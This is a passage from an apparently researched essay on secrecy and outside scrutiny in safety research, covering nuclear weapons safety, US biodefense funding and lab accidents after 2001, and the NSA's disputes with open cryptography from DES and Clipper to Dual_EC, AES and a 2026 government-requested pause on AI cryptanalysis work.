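Scott Sagan and Eric Schlosser emphasise the role of the organisations most. Sagan, a political scientist, studied Thule in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The bomber that crashed had been watching the base's early-warning radar so that commanders could tell a broken communications line from a Soviet attack. This precaution made a bomb accident more dangerous, because if one of the bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost the radar and the bomber at the same moment, just as they would in an attack. Sagan argued that military organisations learn too little from such episodes because they have other goals and want to protect their reputations, which secrecy makes easier. Schlosser, a journalist, reached a similar view in *Command and Control* (2013), which tells the stories of the Damascus explosion and Peurifoy's campaign.

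No American nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear yield by accident. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, the Livermore physicist Ray Kidder told Congress that this record was "perfect". The laboratories had paid for safety research for decades, and it worked. When the explosives in six bombs went off at Palomares and Thule, they caused no nuclear explosion, as the designers had intended. The laboratories sometimes reported their own mistakes. In 1975 Los Alamos and Livermore warned that, according to new calculations, an accident might spread from one stored weapon to its neighbours. Around 1990, after better computer models showed that some warheads were riskier than previously thought, the government quickly modified its nuclear artillery shells.

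Schlosser counts more than 1,000 weapons involved in accidents and lesser incidents between 1950 and 1968. If none of 1,000 weapons produced a nuclear explosion, we can be 95% confident only that the chance was below about three in 1,000 each time, which is 3,000 times Walske's limit. The evidence is weaker than this calculation implies, because many incidents were minor and some early bombs did not have their nuclear cores inside. The record is therefore consistent with excellent engineering, but also with a lot of luck. Goldsboro suggests some of each, since the switch was there by design but was the last safeguard left.

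Sagan and Schlosser make a stronger case about the delay. By 1972 the research was good enough to make the weapons much safer, and the officials who could have used it knew about it. But secrecy confined the argument to people who mostly had a stake in the existing weapons. Critics with no stake got results within about a year of Glenn's visit, though they had an advantage Peurifoy lacked in 1974, because the Cold War was ending and the Air Force lost much less by taking a missile off alert. Many of the weapons Peurifoy wanted to refit were retired instead. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, which was critical of the laboratories, concluded later in the 1990s that retirements had done much to resolve the panel's concerns.

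No university or company could have done warhead safety research without the weapons agencies, so it is more useful to compare the laboratories with the same laboratories under closer outside review. The speed of events after 1989 suggests that such review would have helped. Secrecy also limited what later engineers could learn. Stevens wrote his history at the lowest level of restriction he could so that weapons specialists could read it. The Department of Energy raised its classification to Secret and released a censored version only after the National Security Archive requested it in 2014.

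## Biodefense after the 2001 anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The government had spent $414 million on civilian biodefense in fiscal 2001, and by 2005 it was spending about $7.6 billion a year. Much of the research money went to a civilian health agency, which passed it to universities. The case shows what can happen when a government treats a subject as national security but leaves most of the research outside its weapons laboratories.

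Biodefense means protecting people against a biological attack, mostly by developing vaccines, drugs and detectors. Biosecurity means keeping dangerous organisms away from anyone who might steal or misuse them, for example by locking the freezer where a laboratory stores its anthrax. Biosafety means preventing accidental infections and escapes, for example by using ventilated cabinets that keep spores out of researchers' lungs. After 2001, most of the money went to biodefense, while most of the new rules dealt with biosecurity.

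### Where the money went

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), received most of the new research money. The president's budget for 2003 proposed the largest increase that any NIH institute had ever had, according to *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health* (2002) by Anthony Fauci, then NIAID's director. The yearly figures below come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). Federal fiscal years start in October, so the letters arrived around the start of fiscal 2002.

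| Fiscal year | Biodefense ($ million) | All other NIAID research ($ million) | Biodefense share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 2% |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 2% |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 8% |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 32% |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 39% |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 39% |
| 2006 (estimate) | 1,664 | 2,695 | 38% |

The 2003 figure leaves out another $371 million for biodefense buildings.

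NIAID's accounts list biodefense spending separately, but they do not show how much the institute spent on learning how laboratory accidents happen. Some of the building money paid for safety equipment, such as filters and sealed rooms, but installing equipment is different from studying whether it works and how people misuse it. After a series of accidents in 2014, a federal expert panel recommended that the government support a programme of applied biosafety research, which suggests that it had been supporting little such research.

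Biosecurity also received little money. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculated that efforts to stop states and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons had received less than 2% of federal bioweapons-related funding since 2001. That figure covers work at home and abroad but excludes what laboratories spent on their own guards and locks.

### The microbiologists' letter

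In February 2005 more than 700 microbiologists wrote to the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, to complain that biodefense was displacing more important research. Richard Ebright, a chemist at Rutgers University, organised the letter, and *Science* published it in March as Altman, Bassler and colleagues (2005), *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni*. The signatories used a public database to compare NIAID grants from 1996–2000 with those from 2001 to January 2005. Grants mentioning the main bioweapons agents rose from 33 to 497. Grants for model microorganisms, the well-understood species scientists study to learn how bacteria work in general, fell from 490 to 289, or 41%. Grants for disease-causing microbes outside biodefense fell from 627 to 457, or 27%.

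NIAID replied that the second period was eight months shorter than the first, which is true but accounts for only part of the decline. Grants per year still fell by about 32% for model organisms and about 16% for other pathogens.

NIAID's other criticisms were stronger. The signatories had looked at grants from only four review panels, while the number of panels handling bacterial physiology had grown from 21 to 30. They had also searched grant summaries for words such as "plague", which appears in many summaries of projects that do not study it. Some anthrax and plague grants had counted as ordinary microbiology before 2003 and as biodefense afterwards, so part of the apparent shift was only a change of label.

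The signatories said that biodefense had diverted money from other research, but NIAID's budget is strong evidence against this. NIAID's non-biodefense research grew by 52% between 2000 and 2005, while non-biodefense research across the whole NIH grew by 50%. If money had been diverted from NIAID's other research, that research should have grown more slowly than the NIH's. Spending on tuberculosis, which the signatories used as an example of neglect, more than doubled between 2000 and 2004, partly because NIAID counted drug-resistant tuberculosis as a biodefense concern. NIAID also argued that the White House had already decided to spend the new money on biodefense, and that the only question was whether the NIH, the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security would get it.

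The signatories had a better case about priorities. NIAID listed large increases for many disease-causing microbes but gave no count for model organisms, so it never answered the complaint about them. By its own figures, non-biodefense project grants fell from 3,478 in 2003 to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, while biodefense grants rose from 491 to 887. NIAID blamed inflation, but the average non-biodefense grant grew by about 16% in those two years while consumer prices rose by about 6%, so inflation explains less than half of that growth.

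The biodefense money probably added to existing research funding, and it drew scientists towards a short list of organisms. The dispute between the signatories and NIAID resembled the one between Forman and Kevles over military money in physics. It was also about two kinds of disease research, and neither side brought up biosafety.

### The select agent rules

The United States started controlling dangerous pathogens before 2001. In 1995 an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria from a culture collection. No law prevented him from owning them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. From 1997, anyone who shipped or received an organism on a list of "select agents" had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015). Morse worked at the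 CDC and had helped lead the committee that designed these first rules.

When the FBI investigated the anthrax letters, it asked the CDC which laboratories had the attacker's strain. The CDC could name only laboratories that had shipped or received it since 1997. Congress then required anyone who had a select agent to register, and required the FBI to check everyone who worked with one.

These security laws also helped biosafety. Registered laboratories have to write a biosafety plan, train their staff and report any release. Inspectors use checklists drawn partly from the federal biosafety manual, which is otherwise only guidance. But the rules cover only the listed organisms, which officials chose mainly with attacks in mind. In 2007, The Scientist's *Congress admits biosafety gaps* reported that laboratories working with the SARS virus or hantavirus did not have to report mishaps.

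Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories submitted 727 reports of theft, loss or release under the rules, according to Morse. None involved theft, 88 involved losses, and 639 involved releases. Investigators confirmed only one of the losses, a fungus that went missing in shipment, and the FBI concluded that a shipping facility had destroyed it. The security rules may have prevented thefts, but almost nine-tenths of the reports concerned safety.

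Germany, by contrast, had anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but no attack, and it passed no new biosecurity law in response. Its government treated bioterrorism as part of the problem of infectious disease and relied on biosafety laws dating back to 1900, which require scientists to have a licence to work with dangerous pathogens. A country that treats pathogens as a health problem can therefore regulate all of them, though Germany might have chosen differently if an attack had killed five people there.

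### What the rules cost

In 2010, Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of these laws in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers on two select agents, anthrax and Ebola, from before and after 2002. For comparison, they also counted papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the rules do not cover.

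| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Papers on *Klebsiella*, the comparison bacterium, also became more expensive, although the rules did not apply to it. Dividing by that increase leaves a cost per paper about 3.7 times higher for anthrax and about 1.5 times higher for Ebola.

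The rules probably caused some of the remaining increase. Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, interviewed Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, and some of the scientists she had spoken to. They said that the paperwork was overwhelming and that grant money went to cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that clearance to enter her laboratory took about a month in 1998, but new staff now waited six to nine months to enter even a laboratory one containment level lower.

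Morse doubts that the rules explain everything. Animal experiments in high-containment laboratories are expensive, and universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. NIAID had also told biodefense researchers to concentrate on products, and a team that spends its money testing a vaccine will publish fewer papers than one that studies how a bacterium grows. The study cannot separate these causes.

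The other results were better than many scientists had expected. The number of papers rose each year, more institutions took part, and military laboratories worked more with others. New scientists entered the field, although many soon left. Co-authorship between American and foreign scientists grew for Ebola but fell for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The decline is puzzling because the rules should have affected that work least. In a later survey, 93.4% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these organisms.

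### More laboratories and no one in charge

Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 3 is for organisms that can spread through the air and cause serious disease, and level 4 is for the most dangerous, such as Ebola. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted five level 4 laboratories in the United States before 2001 and seven in 2009, with a total of 13 expected once those under way had opened. The number of registered level 3 laboratories rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008.

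The hazard probably did not triple with the number of laboratories. The number of people permitted to handle select agents rose by only about 24% in the same four years, from 8,335 to 10,365. Some institutions counted a single room as a laboratory and others a whole suite, and some built level 3 rooms they did not yet need. Still, more people were handling dangerous organisms in more places, and many of them were new to the work.

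GAO surveyed twelve federal agencies and found that none was responsible for tracking all these laboratories or assessing their total risk. Nobody knew how many unregistered level 3 laboratories there were. Each agency had built what it thought it needed with whatever money Congress approved. Occupational Health & Safety's *Dingell Uneasy About Biosafety Labs' Proliferation* (2007) reported that John Dingell, who chaired the House committee responsible, asked whether the country had "simply begun an arms race against ourselves". Without an overall count of laboratories, no one could calculate an accident rate, a basic measure in safety research.

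### The FBI's suspect

In August 2008 the FBI alleged that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had sent the anthrax letters alone. He had worked on anthrax vaccines there for years. He had died by suicide in July, and prosecutors had not charged him, so no court ever tested the evidence.

The FBI relied partly on genetic tests that linked the spores in the letters to a flask in Ivins's care. A National Academies committee concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. Some of Ivins's colleagues also doubted that he could have made them without anyone noticing. The committee did not assess the FBI's other evidence, which included his late nights in the laboratory. It is more likely that the spores came from a government laboratory than that a court would have convicted Ivins.

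If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the letters, the anthrax came from a biodefense programme, and the attack then led the government to spend billions on biodefense. That response also gave more people access to anthrax and similar organisms. The FBI's background checks might not have caught Ivins, who already had permission to work with anthrax. In February 2009 his old laboratory stopped its work on select agents because its inventory did not match what was in its freezers, according to FAS's *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*. Missing records weaken both security and safety because staff cannot contain vials they do not know about.

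### Accidents at the CDC and in Sverdlovsk

In June 2014, staff at a CDC laboratory that prepared for bioterrorism sent anthrax samples to less protected laboratories, wrongly believing the bacteria were dead. Dozens of workers took antibiotics, though none fell ill. The CDC then disclosed that its influenza laboratory had sent out a sample contaminated with dangerous H5N1 bird flu. That July, workers on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room.

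Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports that the CDC halted shipments of its most hazardous materials on 11 July. Five days later, GAO said that nobody was in charge of planning for high-containment laboratories and that their oversight was fragmented and self-policing. It had made similar criticisms in 2007 and 2009. The accidents happened in some of the country's most secure laboratories and resulted from ordinary mistakes in procedure and record-keeping.

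The Soviet Union had a far worse accident and hid it. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat story plausible, then mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

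The cover-up also kept medical knowledge from doctors elsewhere. Some Sverdlovsk victims fell ill as late as six weeks after the leak, which showed that spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before they cause disease. American doctors relied partly on this in 2001, when they advised people exposed to the letters to take antibiotics for 60 days. If the letters had come before 1992, the doctors would have had only animal experiments to go on.

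By contrast, the CDC published an account of its anthrax accident in about a month. But American openness also depended on someone looking for problems. A Texas A&M University worker caught brucellosis, a livestock disease, in 2006, and the university didn't tell the CDC until the next year, after a campaign group had requested its records. In 2015 the Pentagon learned that an Army site in Utah had been mistakenly shipping live anthrax for more than a decade.

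### The bird flu papers

Most biodefense research was unclassified, so scientists could publish it. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one led from Wisconsin, found that H5N1 could become able to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIAID had helped fund both teams. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on research that others might misuse, recommended that journals leave out the details of the experiments.

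Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed to know which changes to look for in wild viruses, and that other scientists could not check the results without seeing them. The board worried that somebody might repeat the work to cause harm. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to suspend such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, and both appeared in full by June. The Dutch government had required its team to apply for an export licence before sending its paper to *Science*, under rules meant to prevent the spread of weapons.

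The board's job was to consider misuse, and it largely left the risk of accidents to others. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and other critics thought an accident was the greater danger, because one laboratory worker infected with a virus that spreads easily between people could start a pandemic. The CDC accidents strengthened their argument, and in October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread in mammals. AI safety work later divided similarly between misuse and accidents.

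The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services set up a panel to review such proposals. The department did not name the reviewers or announce that they had approved two H5N1 projects. Journalists found out about the approvals in 2019. A civilian department had kept safety reviews from the public without having to classify them.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

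In 2024 the Biden administration combined the reviews for misuse and for pandemic risk into one policy. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days.

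The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) warns that "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful, could cause widespread deaths and weaken national security. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), relies mostly on accidents as evidence and asserts that one probably caused COVID-19. Scientists still disagree about that, and many think the virus came from animals. The order is still an unusual case of officials using the language of national security to argue for biosafety.

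The White House took 449 days to produce the replacement policy, which it released on 28 July 2026. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes its terms. The policy bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and that falls under any of seven headings, such as making an organism easier to transmit or helping it resist drugs. It can apply to any organism, whereas earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. One independent board will review doubtful projects for every agency, so the funding agency will no longer be the only judge of an experiment. Agencies will report each year to the president's science and budget offices and to the national security adviser.

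The policy has weaknesses too. Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, said it could be too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would frighten scientists away from infectious disease research altogether. Because the wording is broad and a university that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science money for up to five years, cautious universities may drop work that the policy allows. The policy does not cover purely computational research unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The government would need a new law to control privately funded experiments.

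Cobb lists new committees, risk assessments and signed declarations, but no money for studying how laboratory accidents happen. Agencies had until 25 November 2026 to publish their detailed guidance, and work that the NIH paused in 2025 cannot resume until they do. In September, Huxiu counted 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

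## Cryptography: the National Security Agency and open research, 1975 to 2026

In the late 1970s, cryptographers, who design and attack ciphers, had to fight for the freedom to publish their findings because the National Security Agency did the same work in secret. Most biodefense researchers had that freedom after 2001.

A cipher uses a secret key to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Strictly speaking, cryptography concerns security, because the danger comes from an adversary. But a weakness in a cipher is usually a mistake that hurts the people who trusted it. Safety here means whether ciphers protect the people who rely on them, and safety research means looking for weaknesses and designing ciphers without them. Finding a weakness is also the first step towards exploiting it.

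The National Security Agency (NSA), founded in 1952, describes its work as foreign signals intelligence, which includes breaking other countries' codes, and cybersecurity, which includes protecting American ones. These missions hardly conflicted while governments were almost the only users of good ciphers, since the NSA could strengthen America's and attack everyone else's. But by the 1970s banks and companies needed ciphers too, and a product that protected an American bank could also protect a foreign embassy.

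### The disputes over publication, 1977–1981

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the recipient has the key that opens it. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical method, known as RSA. An eavesdropper can break RSA by factoring a very large number into its two primes, but this is extremely hard. Britain's code-breaking agency, GCHQ, had discovered both ideas by 1973 but kept them secret until 1997, so without the academics the public might have waited decades for them.

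In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published much of the open research on cryptography. He did not mention his employer. American law treated ciphers as munitions, and Meyer warned that authors who sent technical details abroad without a licence might be committing a crime. Foreigners read the institute's journals and attended its conferences, so the warning covered nearly all its work. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

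The letter frightened people anyway. On the advice of Stanford's lawyers, Hellman presented his students' work himself at a conference that October, because a long court case could have ruined a student's career. The MIT group had promised readers of *Scientific American* copies of its RSA paper but held them back for months. In May 1978 the Justice Department privately advised the White House that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing would violate the First Amendment.

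The government also used patent law. Under a 1951 Act, it can forbid an inventor to discuss an invention described in a patent application. In April 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for a cipher device he had developed with a grant from the National Science Foundation, which funds civilian research. His university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order in June.

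In 1980 the dispute spread to research funding when the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it would not pay for part of his proposed project because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman did not want the NSA's money because he feared the agency could then classify his results. After the dispute became public, the Foundation agreed to keep funding cryptography, and researchers could choose whether to apply to the NSA. Research budgets would not have reflected Adleman's fear of classification, since he had been offered full funding.

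Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, argued that open research could ruin the agency's ability to read foreign messages. He asked for talks with academics, and in 1981 a panel set up by the American Council on Education proposed a compromise in which authors would send papers to the NSA before publishing them. The NSA could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, who sat on the panel, dissented because he thought restrictions would weaken the protection of civilian computers.

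Some authors sent their papers to the NSA, which seldom objected and could do little to stop publication when it did. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students Hellman had stood in for. A reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it online. The voluntary system gradually fell out of use.

These episodes delayed a few papers by months and probably scared off some people, though no one can now say how many. They did not stop the field, which began holding its own annual conference in 1981. Nuclear scientists had less room to resist, because the Atomic Energy Act made nearly everything about their subject secret from the start. The NSA had no such law for cryptography, and most of the people it wanted to quiet did not work for it.

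### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, invited proposals for a cipher that banks and government offices could use for unclassified data. It received nothing suitable and tried again in 1974. IBM then offered a design, and the Bureau, which had little expertise in ciphers, asked the NSA to assess it. The resulting cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

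Critics suspected that the NSA had sabotaged the Data Encryption Standard. They objected to a set of tables at the centre of the cipher and to the length of the key.

DES scrambles each block of data sixteen times, each time using eight tables to replace small groups of bits with others. IBM would not explain how it had chosen the numbers in the tables, so outsiders wondered whether they hid a secret way in. In 1990 Shamir and another Israeli cryptographer, Eli Biham, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which helped explain the choice. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Some differences between a table's inputs make certain differences between its outputs more likely than chance, and the attacker can trace these through the cipher to work out parts of the key. Biham and Shamir found that DES was surprisingly resistant, and their best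 attack on the whole cipher needed about 2^47 (140 trillion) chosen messages. The cipher would have been much easier to break if its designers had filled the tables at random.

Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained why in 1994 in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*. The IBM team knew about this attack by 1974 and chose the tables to resist it. The NSA knew about it too. After discussions with the agency, IBM kept its design rules secret, because publishing them would have revealed the attack and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

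So the NSA had helped to protect DES users from an attack that outsiders did not know about. But the secrecy hurt people who designed or used other ciphers. In the late 1980s Japanese engineers designed a fast cipher called FEAL without knowing about the attack, and Biham and Shamir broke it easily. The secrecy also kept the NSA from answering critics who were wrong about the tables.

The critics were right that the NSA had pushed for a shorter DES key. An NSA history of the period, later released in part, reports that the agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 1978 summary of an inquiry into DES found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough, but had not tampered with the design.

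An attacker with no better method can try every key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so trying every 64-bit key takes 256 times as much work as trying every 56-bit key. In 1977 Diffie and Hellman proposed a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, at an estimated cost of $20 million. The Bureau thought this far too optimistic. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a smaller machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. It found a DES key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possibilities. The table shows how long each machine would take to try every key. On average, an attacker would find the right one in half that time.

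| Key length | Number of keys | Diffie and Hellman's proposed machine | The 1998 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 second | 12 seconds |
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 5 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 20 hours | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 7 months | 6.5 years |

A government would have needed about $5 billion to search all 64-bit keys as fast as Diffie and Hellman's $20 million machine could search all 56-bit keys. The 56-bit key therefore left DES strong enough to stop criminals in the 1970s but perhaps not a rich intelligence agency, which fits the NSA's interests as a codebreaker. Nobody has shown that the NSA broke DES in those years.

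The NSA's influence on DES mostly helped safety at first, because the strengthened tables protected data from the day the cipher came into use, while the short key became a serious problem only as computers improved. By the late 1990s, the harm from the short key outweighed the benefit of the tables, and banks had to encrypt their data three times with different keys while they waited for a replacement.

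### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip called Clipper for encrypting telephone calls. Its cipher had an 80-bit key, much longer than that of DES, but each chip would also have a built-in key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. With legal authorisation, the police could obtain both halves and listen in. The NSA designed the cipher and kept its workings secret.

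For this to work, each chip had to send the information police needed along with the call, in a 128-bit field. The field contained the chip's serial number, an encrypted copy of the key for that call, and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip used the checksum to verify that the field was genuine, and refused to decrypt the call if the checksum was wrong.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, experimented with a card that used the same system. The check was a 16-bit number, so a random field had a one in 65,536 chance of passing. Blaze could try random fields until one passed, which would take 42 minutes on average at about 38 milliseconds per attempt. The call would then have the full protection of the cipher, but the police could learn nothing from the field.

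Blaze's attack was a bigger problem for the police than for the chip's users, and few people would have waited 42 minutes before a telephone call to use it. But the flaw was in the part around the secret cipher, and an outside panel that the government had invited to inspect the cipher the year before had found no problem with it. Blaze found the flaw within weeks of getting the hardware. Companies and civil liberties groups already opposed the chip, mostly because they did not trust the government with the keys, and the government had given it up by 1996.

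### Export-grade ciphers

American companies could not freely export strong encryption until 2000, so in the 1990s they sold foreign customers versions with short keys, typically 40 bits for an ordinary cipher and 512 bits for RSA. RSA keys have to be much longer because an attacker can break them by finding prime factors, which is far quicker than trying every possible key. Web browsers and servers had to work with both versions, so engineers put the weak options into the software that everyone used, including Americans.

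The weak ciphers were still in use fifteen years after the law ended. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack on web connections. An attacker between a browser and a server could change the browser's request so that the server offered an export-grade RSA key. Bugs in many browsers made them accept the key even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could then factor the 512-bit key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing. Roughly a third of secure websites were vulnerable, including the NSA's own.

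Two months later another team announced Logjam, an attack on the method that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976 for agreeing on a key. The flaw was in the web's encryption protocol itself. Many servers shared the same 512-bit prime number, so an attacker could do about a week of calculation on that prime and then break each connection in around a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

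No one at the NSA planned either attack. Software companies share some of the blame because they could have deleted the export options in 2000. But the export rules created the hazard, and no government body took responsibility for removing it when the rules changed. The harm was probably modest by 2015, because researchers found the flaws and companies repaired them quickly, but nobody can rule out that intelligence agencies had used them for years before.

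### The Dual_EC random number standard

Dual_EC damaged the NSA's reputation more than anything else in this history. Every cipher needs unpredictable numbers for its keys. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the Bureau of Standards, approved four methods for producing them, including Dual_EC, which the NSA had promoted.

Dual_EC uses points on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which one can add points together. It is easy to multiply a point by a number, that is, to add it to itself that many times, but practically impossible to work backwards from the result to the number. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s. At each step it

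1. multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of the result, sQ;
2. multiplies P by s and keeps the horizontal coordinate of that result, sP, as its next secret number.

Suppose whoever chose the points made sure that P = dQ and kept the number d. That person can take an output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 bits that the generator left out, and recover the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, whose horizontal coordinate is the generator's next secret number. The person can then predict everything the generator produces from that point on, including other people's keys.

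Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in 2007. The NSA had supplied the points, but they did not accuse anyone, since nobody could tell from the points whether d had ever existed. In September 2013 newspapers reported that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC and withdrew it in 2014. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

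An intruder can exploit a backdoor without having its designer's key, as probably happened at Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment. Juniper had used Dual_EC with its own Q. In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced that Q with another, which probably allowed the intruder to decrypt customers' traffic. The intruder did not need to know the NSA's d, because Dual_EC was already in the code and only Q had to be changed. Juniper did not find the change until 2015.

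Public scrutiny was not enough in this case. Cryptographers had publicly described the problem with Dual_EC six years before NIST acted, and most of them avoided it, partly because it was slow. But some companies used it because they trusted a government standard more than a conference talk.

### The Advanced Encryption Standard competition

NIST had already done better. In 1997 it invited anyone in the world to propose a replacement for DES with keys of at least 128 bits. Fifteen teams from several countries entered. They had to publish and justify their designs, and they spent two years attacking one another's ciphers. Cryptographers broke the entry from Germany's Deutsche Telekom at the same conference where its designers presented it. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and it became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) the next year.

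The NSA advised NIST and tested how fast the finalists ran in hardware, but NIST made the choice and published its reasons. In 2003 the NSA approved AES with its longer key lengths for top secret information. The best published attack on the 128-bit version takes about a quarter of the work of trying every key, which is far too much to be practical. DES is a fairly close comparison because it was the same sort of product, with the same standards agency and the same adviser. AES received much better scrutiny than DES, with no obvious loss of strength.

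NIST could not have run such a contest in 1973, when its first request for ciphers produced nothing usable. By 1997, hundreds of cryptographers in universities and companies could judge one, largely because Davida, Adleman and others had kept the field open. This is the best argument against Inman's position, but it does not refute him, because nobody outside the NSA can say what the agency lost the ability to read. The NSA also kept its influence on civilian standards after AES, as NIST's approval of Dual_EC five years later showed.

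### The pause that the government requested in 2026

In 2026 the dispute returned, with AI companies in place of the universities. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that deals with AI companies, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal it.

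VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, relies on two unnamed people who said all three had complied. One of them said Anthropic had been holding back since October, and both said Google's work had almost stopped in November.

On 2 December, the NSA and two other government offices told the public in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", and that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA's own press release that day was more alarming. It called the discoveries, together with the existing worry about quantum computers, a "significant threat", and told the operators of classified and military systems to change their encryption faster. Both statements can be right, because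 a weakness that nobody can exploit this year may still endanger equipment that has to last fifteen years.

The advice was to adopt post-quantum cryptography. A large quantum computer could quickly solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve ciphers, so NIST has standardised replacements based on different mathematics. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the new standards. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and would not publish their methods. Both companies planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

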